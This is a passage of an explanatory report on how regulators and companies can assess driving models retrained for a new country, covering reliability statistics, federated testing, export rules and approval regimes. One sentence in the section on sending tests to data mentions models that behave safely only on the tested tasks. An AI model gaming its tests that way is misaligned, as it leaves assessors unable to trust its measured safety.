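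### When the model and the place both change

Regional retraining changes both the system and its environment, whereas Littlewood's bound allows only the system to change and the August framework only the environment. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) likewise covers a new version of a car or the same car in a new environment, but not both. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave the case where both change to future work.

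Salako and colleagues point out that their formulas hold whatever has changed between A and B, provided that someone can justify the confidence that B is no worse. Justifying that confidence is a bigger obstacle than the mathematics. For a regional version, justifying it means comparing the retrained model in B directly with the old model in A.

A company could try to build this confidence in two steps. It would argue that the old model is no worse in B than in A (the environment effect), and that the retrained model is no worse in B than the old one (the retraining effect). If it is 90 per cent confident in each step, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 20 per cent, so the combined claim is guaranteed only 80 per cent confidence.

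That loss can wipe out the value of the old record. Salako and colleagues give an example of a car that moves from one city to another. The target is at most one fatal event per 100 million miles, with 95 per cent confidence. The engineering goal is a hundred times stricter, and the company is 90 per cent confident of meeting it in each city. Without the old record, it would need 75.5 million new miles without a death. Their formulas give these results for different levels of no-worse-than confidence:

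| Confidence that B is no worse | Fewest new miles needed | Old miles required for this |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75.5 million | None, since old miles do not help |
| 95% | About 17 million | About 460 million |
| 99% | None | About 90 million |

To reach 95 per cent overall, the company would need 97.5 per cent confidence in each step. The jump from 95 to 99 per cent also shows how sensitive the answer is to an estimated number. At 99 per cent, the company could enter B without driving any test miles there, which few regulators would accept based on a formula alone.

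The two-step argument also fails when companies most need it. They usually retrain because the old model drives worse in B, as the Boston model did in Singapore, so the argument's claim about the old model is false. The retrained model may still be as safe in B as the old one was in A, but the company has to compare those two directly, and most of the evidence for that comparison will come from new tests in B.

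### Where the no-worse-than confidence comes from

In 2020, Littlewood and colleagues knew of no real case in which anyone had assigned a value to c. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues base their 90 per cent on the share of adverse scenarios, which falls from 14 per cent in winter to 9 per cent in summer. This drop is a good reason to expect summer to be easier, but they give no rule for deriving 90 per cent from those two figures.

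Some changes justify more confidence in the new version than others. Salako and colleagues consider a system that gains an independent safety monitor but is otherwise unchanged. The old system would also have failed in nearly every situation where the new one fails, so confidence that the new system is at least as safe can be very high. An adapted driving model with an added emergency brake would not justify the same confidence, because the model's weights have changed too.

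For a corrected program, Littlewood and colleagues suggest estimating c, the probability that the new version is no worse than the old one, from how often similar corrections have made programs worse. They propose 0.5 as a cautious value because attempts to fix a fault succeed more often than not. Retraining is less targeted, so a developer could instead estimate c from measured transfers between cities and from repeated training runs, but it would need many comparable cases to justify a value of 0.95.

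A company can also make the claim easier to defend by making its tests in A harder. If a car has driven in A mostly at night and in heavy rain, conditions in B may well be milder than the test conditions. Salako and colleagues accept such stress testing as a basis for a no-worse-than claim, as long as each type of situation is equally difficult in both places and the testers have correctly identified the difficult ones. The approach covers only difficulties that exist in A.

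### Independence and the quality of the records

All of these calculations assume that trials are independent, but road tests rarely are. A car that repeats one route in the same weather encounters nearly the same scenario many times. If 3,000 trials consist of 300 groups of ten near-copies, they are worth about 300 trials. At 95 per cent confidence, they then rule out only failure probabilities above 1 per cent, rather than above 0.1 per cent.

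Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, include doubt about whether test results are independent in the conservative calculation. They found that unless the assessor starts with enough confidence, a long run of successes will eventually lower confidence in the system. The successes could mean that the system is reliable, or that good results come in long streaks and the bad streak has yet to begin. In some cases, a flawless record justified less confidence than a record with some failures. A company that pools old and new results should therefore report how many distinct routes, days and weather conditions those results cover, as well as the number of miles.

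The records also need enough detail about each failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a safety monitor that can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. They suppose the monitor works long enough without failure to reach 95 per cent confidence and then fails once. A finite number of further successes restores that confidence if the log records only that a failure occurred, but no number can restore it if the log records the type of failure and the assessor has assumed only that the monitor's total failure rate is above zero.

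The detailed log gives the harsher result because the stated beliefs allow for an acceptable monitor that almost never fails in that particular way. In the worst case, a single such failure shows that the monitor is not acceptable. An assessor cannot see this possibility from the vague log, so even a cautious calculation based on it can be too optimistic. An assessor who can also justify a minimum rate for each type of failure needs only a finite number of further successes.

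This matters for the summaries that companies send abroad in place of recordings. An assessor in A could draw too favourable a conclusion from a summary that gives only the number of failures.

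## Testing a model where its data must stay

An assessor abroad may receive only a summary of a retrained model's failures. Suppose engineers in country A validated a driving model, and a local team retrained it in country B. When the retrained model hits a kerb in B, the engineers in A would normally watch the recording, look for similar scenes in the training data and check whether the old model makes the same mistake. Strict export rules can prevent all of this, including viewing the recording remotely.

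Chen Yichi of the engineering firm KPIT China told an industry conference that carmakers had often dropped data collection from their overseas projects and sold the cars with driver assistance switched off or only partly active, according to Gasgoo's *Exporting Smart Driving* (2026). Chen attributed this to cost rather than technical difficulty.

### Sending the tests to the data

Medicine has the most experience with this problem, because hospitals can rarely share patients' scans. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton et al., 2023) describes a platform that sends the model to the hospital, an approach called federated evaluation. The hospital runs one program that converts its scans to a common format and checks their quality. It then downloads the model, runs it on its own computers, and uses another program to compare the model's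 output with the doctors' labels. The scores go to a central server only after the hospital approves them.

Scores reveal far less about patients than a model's weights would, and the test can run without a network connection, which makes it easier to check what leaves the building. But the hospital could copy the model, and because uploads need its approval, it could withhold a bad result. An assessor should require every planned test to be registered before it starts, so that a missing result is noticeable.

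The approach works on a large scale, though slowly. For *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (2025), Zenk, Baid and colleagues sent 41 models for outlining brain tumours to 32 institutions on six continents. Setting up the software took several weeks, and technical problems prevented five institutions from running all the models. The best models had similar scores at any one institution, but their scores varied much more between institutions. The organisers plan another round for 2027 with patients from four continents, according to *The Federated Tumor Segmentation and Classification (FeTS++) Challenge* (2026).

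A developer that sees the tests in advance could train its model to pass them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns of models that behave safely only on the tested tasks. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that many proposals for outside testing protect the developer's model but let the developer read the tests.

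Special hardware can keep both secret. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor whose memory even the computer's operator cannot read. The processor computes a fingerprint of the files it loads, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters them. It then signs a report containing the fingerprint with a key that can be traced to the manufacturer. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running AI safety tests this way and publishing the signed results.

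An assessor in A could then verify that a particular model got a particular score on particular files, but the signature is no evidence that the files represent B's roads or that their labels are correct. Both countries would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. The main systems listed in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) come from Intel, AMD and Arm, and a Chinese authority may not want to rely on them.

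### Sending evaluators

An accredited evaluator working in B can find problems that a signature would not reveal. The evaluator can watch the failures, check labels, and look for test streets that also appear in the training data. The assessor in A then has to trust the evaluator's judgement, but no longer relies only on the company's.

Label checks are especially valuable. After the tumour challenge, 16 institutions could share 1,201 of their test cases with the organisers, one of whom inspected them all. The labels or images had major errors in 125 cases (10.4 per cent), including empty outlines and duplicate scans. Removing these cases did not change the results significantly. A driving test would be more sensitive to such errors, because it cannot measure a failure rate of 0.1 per cent if a tenth of its scenes have wrong labels.

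Zenk and colleagues also ranked the cases by how well a leading model's outlines matched the labels, and the worst-matching fifth contained 54.4 per cent of the errors. An evaluator could save time by starting with such cases, but would miss almost half of the errors by stopping there.

It is unclear whether giving foreign evaluators access to the data in China would count as exporting it. The guidelines treat access by institutions or individuals "outside the territory" as export, in Geopolitechs' translation, and a visiting engineer is inside the territory but works for an institution outside it. Using an accredited Chinese laboratory would avoid this uncertainty, and one with a mapping qualification could also handle the road data. Both foreign and Chinese evaluators could still leak details through their notes.

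### A shared base with small regional additions

A company can make testing easier by bringing a frozen base model into B and training only a small set of extra weights there, as in the LoRA method. At the same conference, Du Jianning of the software company JetBrains suggested a similar split, with a shared layer for all markets and local processing of sensitive data.

The assessor in A can compare fingerprints to confirm that the base is the model A tested. Switching off the additions restores that model exactly, so testers in B can easily run the old and new versions side by side. But the additions can still change any of the model's behaviour, and the size of a change in the weights is a poor guide to its effect on safety, as the Korean tests of Tiny Aya showed. The assessor also has to trust B's account of the training data. The additions may retain traces of the local recordings, because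 the company trains them only on those recordings.

### Federated learning

Federated learning trains one shared model without pooling the recordings. A central server sends the model to each country, where a local team trains it further and returns the updated weights. The server combines the weights, often by averaging them, and sends the result back for another round. Bosch, the German car-parts supplier, presented this approach at the conference as a way for carmakers to enter foreign markets.

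NVIDIA already uses federated learning to train driving models. Its *Federated Learning in Autonomous Vehicles Using Cross-Border Training* describes a server in Japan that exchanges model weights with two training centres. The training uses sensor data from both China and the United States (NVIDIA, 2024). The company has released a dozen models trained this way and reports that most perform as well as or better than locally trained ones. For example, a model trained only in the United States recognised a road sign, but the federated model could also read the numbers on it. NVIDIA does not compare these models with ones trained on pooled data.

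*FedE2E* (Lian and López, 2026) makes that comparison in a driving simulator. It treats the recordings from three simulated towns as the property of separate organisations. Each organisation trained its own model and sent the weights to a server once. The server used recordings from a fourth town to train a new model that also imitated the three organisations' models. The driving score combines how much of a route the car completes with penalties for breaking rules.

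Two medical studies also include a comparison with pooled data. In *Nationwide federated learning for histopathology*, Babendererde, Lemke and colleagues (2026) trained a model at three German hospitals to outline cancer in tissue images. They used the Dice score, which measures how well two outlines overlap, with 1 being a perfect match. *Privacy-preserving federated prediction of health outcomes using multi-center survey data* covers 46,570 people in 27 countries.

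| Test | Separate local models | Federated | Pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score out of 100, one exchange | 50.0 (best) | 55.9 | 63.3 |
| Driving score out of 100, five exchanges | 50.0 (best) | 60.4 | 63.3 |
| Cancer outlines, Dice score | Lower than federated | 0.754 | 0.719 |
| Health survey, accuracy | 0.82 (average) | 0.84 | 0.85 |

In the driving test, one exchange closed 44 per cent of the gap between the best local model and the pooled one, and five exchanges closed 78 per cent. All the driving models were far from ready for real roads, since even the pooled model completed only 29 per cent of its routes. The German federated model beat its pooled counterpart, but this could be chance because there were only 12 training cases. Its score varied by hospital, from 0.691 in Leipzig to 0.822 in Cologne.

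Federated learning makes a shared model easier to train but harder to keep validated. Every round changes the weights in all countries, so a round meant to improve driving in country B also replaces the model that country A has already tested. The new model may be worse. In the simulator, the share of successful routes fell from 24.7 to 21.2 per cent after the second exchange, then rose to 25.6 per cent after the third.

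An assessor in A can test each combined model on A's own data but cannot check B's training data. The updates can also reveal that data. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) reconstructed 94 to 100 per cent of the images in batches of up to 128 from only one round's update. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) notes that participants can detect a server that tampers with the model to extract data. The 2026 attack needs no tampering, but it relies on an update calculated from a single batch. Updates that combine days of training, as NVIDIA's may, are probably harder to reverse.

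Adding random noise to the updates hides individual images but can make the model much less accurate. *Federated Learning with Differential Privacy for Ultrasound Breast Cancer Classification* reports that noise lowered accuracy by 10 to 50 percentage points in a simulated federation. The paper attributes the drop partly to the strong noise it used and cites a gentler method that lost only 3 to 5 points. Without noise, the best federated models reached 99 to 100 per cent of the accuracy achieved with pooled data in telling normal from abnormal scans.

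### Shared scenario libraries

Both countries can also test on simulated scenes that contain no recordings. Lian and López used the 220 routes of the Bench2Drive benchmark, which any laboratory with the same simulator can run. If the regional version's weights may leave B, an assessor in A can watch every failure in full. If the weights must stay in B, a laboratory there can run the tests and send back the results.

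The assessor has to trust that the simulated traffic resembles B's. Engineers can build some of it from public sources. At the conference, Bosch's Huang Luoyi cited a German law that requires drivers in stopped traffic to leave a path for ambulances, and anyone can turn that rule into a scenario. Driving habits are harder to learn from public documents. Zhang Wei of the supplier Knowhow described a project in Eastern Europe where the car's warnings went off constantly because local drivers follow one another so closely, a habit that a scenario library based on the traffic code would have missed.

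Such a library reveals little about B, but part of it should stay secret so that developers cannot train on it. China may also soon have common guidance for its own tests. On 10 November 2026, a standards subcommittee published six drafts on AI in vehicles, including one on testing end-to-end driving systems, according to Newly Possible's *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. Consultation on the drafts ends on 10 December.

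### Permission to export the results

Evidence produced in B may itself fall under export rules. China's rules would apply roughly as follows.

| What leaves the country | When it may need permission |
|---|---|
| Failure rates and counts | Probably never |
| Descriptions of individual failures | If they reveal a sensitive place or a serious undisclosed vulnerability |
| Recordings of failures | Under the same conditions as other road footage |
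| Federated updates or regional additions | If they meet one of the conditions for model weights, such as state funding |
| Synthetic scenes made from recordings | Under the same conditions as the recordings |

Beijing's city government includes major undisclosed vulnerabilities in vehicles on its list of restricted data. A report that a certain sticker makes a car ignore stop signs could well count, but a report that the car brakes late for scooters probably would not.

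The guidelines forbid companies to split up data to avoid an assessment, so a team cannot get round the limits by sending its recordings home a few at a time. Systems that send car data directly abroad must keep a full copy of the network traffic for a week, and companies must keep logs for at least three years, as Huld explains. Authorities could therefore inspect what a federated system had recently sent. According to 段 and colleagues, the guidelines are linked to separate rules on technology exports, which companies must also consider when sending model weights abroad.

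### A worked protocol

A company can combine several of these methods to estimate each term of the identity. The following example uses invented numbers. Before retraining, the company and assessors from both countries agree on what counts as a failure. They freeze a common suite of 10,000 synthetic scenarios and record fingerprints of the suite, the scoring program and the old model.

Assessors in B set aside 20,000 scenarios recorded on local streets that the company may not use for training. They choose the scenarios to match B's traffic and check the match with the representativeness measures described earlier. The company then retrains the model five times with different random seeds. Before anyone runs the tests, it uses separate data to choose the version it wants to release.

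| Run | Failures | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Old model on the common suite, in A | 20 of 10,000 | A baseline for the two runs below |
| Old model on the common suite, in B | 20 of 10,000 | Difference between the laboratories: none |
| Regional version on the common suite, in B | 45 of 10,000 | Effect of retraining on the common suite: +0.25 points |
| Old model on A's scenarios | 40 of 20,000 | R_A(f_A) = 0.20% |
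| Old model on B's scenarios | 300 of 20,000 | R_B(f_A) = 1.50%, so the environment effect is +1.30 points |
| Regional version on B's scenarios | 50 of 20,000 | R_B(f_B) = 0.25%, so the retraining effect is −1.25 points |
| The other four retrained models on B's scenarios | 42, 46, 58 and 74 of 20,000 | Range of the retraining effect over all five: −1.29 to −1.13 points |

The total change is 1.30 − 1.25 = +0.05 points, with a margin of error of about 0.09 points either way, so the company cannot tell whether the regional version is better or worse in B than the old model was in A. But it knows that in B the old model would have failed six times as often as the regional version, so good results from A would have been a poor reason to release the old model there.

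Retraining more than doubled the failures on the common suite, even though it greatly reduced them on B's scenarios. The common-suite figure is not a term in the identity, because the suite's mix of situations matches neither country's. But the company should find out which scenarios got worse and whether they also occur in B.

The environment effect may include differences in how the two teams built their scenarios. To check this, the team in B can rebuild a sample of A's scenarios from A's recordings, which China's exemption for foreign data would allow. If the old model fails at a different rate on the rebuilt scenarios than on A's originals, the difference comes from how the scenarios were built rather than from the environment.

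The five training runs show how much the result depends on chance. If the company picked the model with 42 failures because it did best on these tests, that figure would probably be too low. Training a large driving model five times is expensive, so the company might do this only for small regional additions.

The final report lists the fingerprints, the results of every run and any departures from the plan. Trusted hardware can sign the record of what the computers did. An accredited evaluator in B signs the parts that require judgement, such as whether the labels are correct and the scenarios realistic. If the old model's weights are not allowed to enter B, the report can give only the total change.

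### Rare failures behind a good average

A failure rate counts all failures equally, regardless of severity. Two regional versions could each fail 50 times in 20,000 scenarios, one with 50 scraped kerbs and the other with 45 scraped kerbs and five injured pedestrians. An assessor who receives only the totals cannot tell which version injured people, and this is the most serious objection to keeping the recordings in B.

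The medical studies support testing a model where its data must stay. Zenk and colleagues found that the best tumour model had a median score above 0.9 at most institutions but failed badly on some patients, even at institutions whose data it had trained on. They could not fully investigate these failures because they lacked case details, which often stay private. *Fair Evaluation of Federated Learning Algorithms for Automated Breast Density Classification* (2024) reports on a contest whose participants never saw the patient data. Their models did well on the contest's test set but worse on outside data and for minority groups.

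A model's safety score can improve because the model fails at its task. In the driving simulator, simply averaging the local models' weights after one exchange produced a car that completed 8 per cent of its routes on average. Because the car barely moved, it committed few infractions and had the best score for avoiding them, 0.93 compared with 0.78 for the model trained on pooled data.

Reporting failures by type and severity would distinguish the two versions with 50 failures each. But a very detailed breakdown can reveal an individual event, such as the only night-time collision near a particular ministry.

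The evaluator in B can also watch all 50 failures and describe each in a standard form, with the road layout, the speeds and what the car did. Engineers in A could use the descriptions to rebuild the failures in simulation and run both models on them. This would recover much of the information missing from the totals, but it probably wouldn't reproduce failures caused by details of the image, such as glare on a wet road. The company could apply to export the few most important recordings of those failures.

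These answers help only with failures that the tests trigger. If a fatal error occurs once in 100,000 scenarios, a random test of 20,000 has an 82 per cent chance of missing it. Moving the recordings to A would not change that figure, but the engineers who know the old model could then search the recordings for dangerous situations to test. While the recordings stay in B, the local team has to do that search.

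## When a retrained model needs a new approval

A company that has tested its retrained model in country B still has to find out whether the old model's approval covers the new one. (Whether B accepts foreign approvals at all is a separate question.) Coverage depends on how the law describes the approved product. For cars, an authority usually approves a vehicle type, which the manufacturer describes in a file of technical data and test reports. For many other products in the European Union, the manufacturer assesses the product for an intended purpose and a known set of risks. A change that fits the old description at most has to be recorded, but one that goes beyond it needs an extension or a new approval.

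This works well for ordinary software. If an engineer corrects the function that limits steering force, comparing the old and new code shows which lines changed, and the engineer can trace which other functions depend on them. If the braking code does not depend on them, the old brake tests remain valid.

Retraining can alter every weight slightly, and engineers cannot tell from the altered weights which behaviour has changed. The amount of new data is also a poor guide to how much behaviour has changed. Hawkins and colleagues made Gemma 3 1B far less safe in English by retraining it on only 1,000 harmless question-and-answer pairs in Portuguese.

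Madala and Do's *The Need for Location-based Machine Learning Models for Level 5 Automated Vehicles* shows how a small update to one model can affect another. In its example, a company retrains a traffic-sign recogniser to read one new sign. International standards for car safety require a change impact analysis, in which engineers look for effects on functions that worked before. They have to confirm that the recogniser still reads the old signs. They also have to retest a separate model that detects wrong-way driving, even though its weights are unchanged, because it relies on the recogniser's output, which has changed.

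### Vehicle updates under UN Regulation 156

The main international rule for cars is UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), which the European Union, Japan and Britain apply, among others. It covers updates made in a workshop as well as over the air, according to itemis' *UNECE R156*. Manufacturers need an audited system for managing updates and must assess whether each update affects an existing approval. They consider whether it adds or alters functions, whether it changes entries in the approval file, and whether the old test results still cover the vehicle.

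The manufacturer also assigns an identification number to the approved software of each regulated system, such as the steering. UL's *Software Update Management Systems* explains that an inspector can read this number from the car to check its approval status. If an update does affect the approval, the authority has to extend the approval or grant a new one, according to slides by Zastrow (2021) of the carmaker Stellantis. Zastrow also warned that national registration laws might not allow such updates to cars already on the road.

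When a driving model is retrained, the hardest part of the assessment is deciding whether the old test results still cover the vehicle. Headlight tests still apply, but tests of how the car behaves at a junction were run on the old weights, so under a strict reading of the regulation they would need to be repeated after almost every retraining. A manufacturer could reply that the car has the same functions as before and only performs them better. The regulation sets no limit on how much a model's behaviour may change, and the manufacturer makes the first assessment, so two companies could treat similar retraining differently.

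### "Substantial modification" in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The provider must put such a system through a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a change is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned for in the first assessment, and if it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

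The think tank CERRE, which received support or input for this work from members including Apple and Microsoft, gives the example of a retailer that regularly retrains its hiring software on the latest twelve months of applications. The kind of data and the purpose stay the same, but the software's relative accuracy across demographic groups could change. Whether that change counts as substantial depends largely on which changes were planned for in the first assessment.

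The Act has a separate exception for systems that continue to learn after sale. Under *Article 43*, changes to these systems do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128* describes these systems as ones that automatically adapt how they carry out their functions. A model that engineers retrain in a data centre and release as an update does not obviously fit this description. Its provider would do better to rely on the general definition, which does not count planned changes to any system as substantial.

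CERRE notes that the Commission's general guide to product rules allows a manufacturer to skip tests in a new assessment if they cover aspects that the change does not affect. This saves a lot of work after an ordinary software edit. After retraining, the manufacturer can safely skip the hardware tests, but can rarely show in advance which behaviour is unaffected.

A planned change to one system can also affect another that depends on it. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to score patients' risk before surgery and another to monitor them for deterioration afterwards. The second system sets its alarm thresholds using the first one's scores. If the first provider recalibrates its model under an approved plan, the alarms may become less reliable, even though neither system has undergone a substantial modification. A driving model has the same weakness if its planner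 relies on a separately trained recogniser.

The 2026 amendments limit where this test applies. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, only a few articles of the AI Act apply to high-risk systems in products covered by certain other safety laws, including those for cars, and the rule on new assessments is not one of them. The amendments let member states permit road tests of such systems under an agreed plan, which could help a company gather local evidence. For most robots, the relevant test is the similar definition in the Machinery Regulation.

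The test still matters for language models used for high-risk purposes. The duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment now start in December 2027, after a delay described in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). If a local firm substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system, it becomes the provider of the modified system. The amended Act then requires the original provider to share technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and to give access for testing where relevant. That could give an assessor much of the evidence about the base model that a regional developer would otherwise lack.

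### The compute threshold for language models

Providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have duties under the AI Act even if nobody uses the models for anything high-risk. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for models that the Act treats as a systemic risk.

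Training compute is roughly

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Fine-tuning keeps N the same, so a company crosses the threshold only if it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. Google trained Gemma 3 1B on 2 trillion tokens, which puts the threshold at about 670 billion. If the 1,000 Portuguese pairs averaged 500 tokens each, they came to half a million tokens, less than a millionth of the threshold. Yet they more than doubled the model's compliance with unsafe requests in English.

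The threshold is therefore not a useful measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed, and the Commission did not design it to be one. It determines who must document a model and publish a summary of its training data, and a modifier's duties cover only the modification. When the original developer retrains its own model, the guidelines treat the result as a later stage of the same model, however much computing power the retraining used.

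### Filing and permits in China

China sorts over-the-air updates by what they change. *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission*, the law firm CMS's summary of a February 2025 notice, describes four cases.

| Kind of update | What the manufacturer needs |
|---|---|
| Leaves the car's main technical parameters unchanged | A filing with the authorities |
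| Changes those parameters | A permit for the changed product and a filing |
| Concerns autonomous driving functions | A permit under the rules for admitting vehicles to the market |
| Repairs a defect | The recall procedure, and a permit if the parameters change |

The parameters include details of the sensors and positioning, the driver-assistance functions, the driver's controls and displays, and the operating system. A Level 2 system, which a driver supervises, could drive quite differently after retraining without any change to these parameters, and a filing would then probably be enough. If the update also lets the car handle roundabouts, as Tesla's December upgrade did, the declared functions probably change and the manufacturer would need a permit.

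A manufacturer that makes a filing must still test the updated car and meet all the technical standards, and the market regulator can examine the filing. A mandatory safety standard for Level 2 systems takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* (2026). Newly Possible reports that a mandatory safety standard for Levels 3 and 4, in which the system does the driving under set conditions, takes effect on 1 July 2027.

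The September 2025 drafting notes for the Level 2 standard list deciding when two systems are the same among the main problems the experts identified at their first meeting. The draft called for one run of each track test, plus 72 hours of driving on motorways and expressways and another 72 on other roads if the system works on both. These tests can expose a badly retrained model but not a slightly worse one. A car that fails a track scenario half the time has an even chance of passing its single run. If a car drives for 72 hours without a failure, the result shows with 95 per cent confidence only that it fails no more than about once per 24 hours of driving.

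### Approving the changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed procedure for retraining. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the maker of an AI-based medical device can submit a plan for future changes together with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release the versions described in it without further applications. Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* explains that each significant change would otherwise need its own authorisation.

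The plan has three parts. The first describes the modifications, which should be specific, limited and verifiable, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. Examples are better accuracy, compatibility with more kinds of input, or better performance for a defined group of patients. The maker must also state how often it will update the device, whether updates are automatic or manual, and whether every device gets the same version or some get a local one.

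The second part is the protocol for making and testing each change. Suppose a company sells a model that detects eye disease in photographs and wants to adapt it to a new type of camera. The protocol describes how the company will collect the new photographs, keep the test images separate from the training images, and retrain the model. It also sets the accuracy measures and the scores the new version must reach on both the old cameras and the new one. If the new version passes, the company can release it and inform users of the change.

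The third part assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, against the device as it was before any of the changes. This matters when a company retrains a model repeatedly, because comparing each version only with the previous one can miss the gradual loss of safety that *SafeAnchor* measured over five rounds.

The maker must file a new submission if a change is not in the plan, or if it cannot meet the plan's methods or acceptance criteria. The changes must also stay within the device's intended use. Unlike the compute threshold, this procedure depends on how the retrained model performs. It also makes the maker commit to a passing score before anyone knows the result, which UN Regulation 156 does not.

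### Retraining at several sites

The FDA's procedure allows local changes, so a company could write one plan for adapting its model at twenty hospitals. The plan should explain which local conditions justify a separate version. Each hospital's version would have its own weights and need its own test, but a small hospital may have too few cases for a useful test. Even if the model makes no errors in 100 cases, its true error rate could still be 3 per cent.

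A company might also keep retraining until a version passes. If an unacceptable model has a 5 per cent chance of passing the test by luck, ten independent attempts have a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one pass. A good plan would limit the number of attempts or require new test data for each one.

Data localization may prevent the authority reviewing the plan from examining the local data. The authority can still approve the protocol in advance and rely on an evaluator in B to confirm that the company followed it. It is harder to decide whether "learn to drive in country B" is specific and limited enough to count as a planned change. Adapting to B's road signs might qualify, but adapting to left-hand traffic affects almost every manoeuvre, so a regulator would have good reason to want a new application.

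### One driving model under each rule

Suppose a company fine-tunes a supervised, Level 2 driving model on local recordings but doesn't change the car's sensors, computer or declared functions. Only two of the five tests apply directly to this car, but the other three show what would happen if a car regulator adopted them.

| Test | Applies to the car? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 156 | Yes, in countries that apply it | The manufacturer assesses the update, and needs an extension if the old tests no longer cover the car |
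| AI Act, substantial modification | No | A new assessment if the retraining affects compliance and the first assessment did not plan for it |
| Commission's compute threshold | No | No new duties, because fine-tuning uses too little computing power |
| China's update rules | Yes | A filing, or a permit if the technical parameters change |
| FDA change control plan | No | No new application if the plan covers the retraining and the new version passes |

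The same weights could therefore need an extension in Germany and only a filing in China, even though they are equally safe in both countries. Whether a new approval is needed also depends heavily on what the provider wrote down beforehand. CERRE points out that providers can choose how broadly to define their first assessment. A broad definition means fewer applications later, but an authority should accept it only with evidence for the whole range of changes it allows.

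The invented test results from the previous section show how a change control plan would work for this car. The regional version failed 50 times in B's traffic and 45 times on the common suite. If the plan allowed at most 100 failures in B's traffic and 30 on the common suite, the company could not release this version under the plan, even though it was six times as reliable as the old one on B's roads. The company would have to improve the model or apply for a new approval and explain why the extra failures do not matter in B.

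This result seems reasonable because the regulator learns about a loss that the local score doesn't show, and a company whose retraining goes as planned avoids the delay. The approach works only if the company and the regulator choose the scenarios and limits well, which is hard before either has much experience with B's traffic.

### The case for separate regional models

Data localization forces some companies to keep a separate model for each region, but Madala and Do argue that this makes safety easier to show. They imagine a company with cars in St. Cloud, Minnesota, where it snows from October to April; Baltimore, where it snows from December to February; and Phoenix, where it doesn't snow. In March, snow causes several crashes in St. Cloud. If all the cars share one model, the company has to show that the corrected version is safe in all three cities before it can update them. If each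 region has its own model, the company retests only the one for St. Cloud, and the other cars keep running as before.

Regional approvals would increase this advantage. A fix to a shared model could require an extension from every authority that approved it, and the slowest one would hold up the release. With separate models, the company needs only one authority's agreement, and any recall can stay within one region.

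Combining fixes into fewer releases can make a shared model require no more testing than separate regional models. Suppose that each of three regions needs four fixes a year. Separate models require 12 rounds of regional testing. A shared model requires 36 if the company releases each fix individually, but only 12 if it combines the fixes into four quarterly releases and tests each release in all three regions. In that case, the benefit of separate models is that a region does not have to wait up to three months for an urgent fix.

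The main drawback of regional versions is that each has less evidence behind it. A fleet running a single, unchanged model might take a year to drive 300 million miles, which would be enough to show that the model is safer than American drivers if there were no deaths. If the company divides the same fleet equally among ten regional versions, each version needs ten years to drive that far. Frequent updates also weaken a shared model's record, but pooling miles across regions is still an advantage.

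Leaving the other regions' models unchanged can also leave a fault in place. Baltimore's model may handle snow as badly as St. Cloud's did, and the company would not find out until the next winter. Madala and Do concede that lessons from one region may not reach the others. Their evidence that regions need separate models is also thin. They ran a standard recognition program on 100 street images from two collections and found one scene, with pedestrians under a sheltered walkway, that had no counterpart in the other collection.

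A company with separate models should therefore treat a crash in one region as a reason to test all its versions for the same fault, even if it then retrains only one.

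## How jurisdictions recognise each other's test results

A carmaker with an approval from country A usually wants country B to accept that approval, so the company doesn't have to repeat the tests. B can accept A's rules, A's assessors, or A's results and approvals. If B adopts A's rules, the company can design one car for both markets, but B's authority still tests it. If B accepts A's assessors, a laboratory in A can test the car against B's rules. If B accepts A's results and approvals, the company can sell the car in B without further tests.

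Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, an authorised auditor inspects a medical-device manufacturer's quality management once, and regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States can all use the report. Each country still decides separately whether to allow a particular device.

None of these arrangements shows that a retrained model behaves like the one A tested. If B trusts A's laboratory completely, it can accept the laboratory's figure for R_A(f_A), the original model's failure rate in A. But B needs to know R_B(f_B), the retrained model's failure rate on B's roads, which the laboratory has not measured.

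### The UN vehicle agreements

A United Nations forum in Geneva administers two treaties on the recognition of vehicle rules. Under the 1958 Agreement, a country that applies a UN Regulation must accept approvals issued under it by every other country that applies it. A headlamp approved by the Dutch authority can therefore be fitted to a car in Japan without a new test.

Under the 1998 Agreement, countries write global technical regulations together but do not accept each other's approvals. A country that votes for a regulation must start its own procedure for adopting it, and may still change or reject the text. This suits the United States, which has no government approvals for others to accept because manufacturers certify their own cars and the regulator checks them once they are in use.

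| | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement | Before a car goes on sale |
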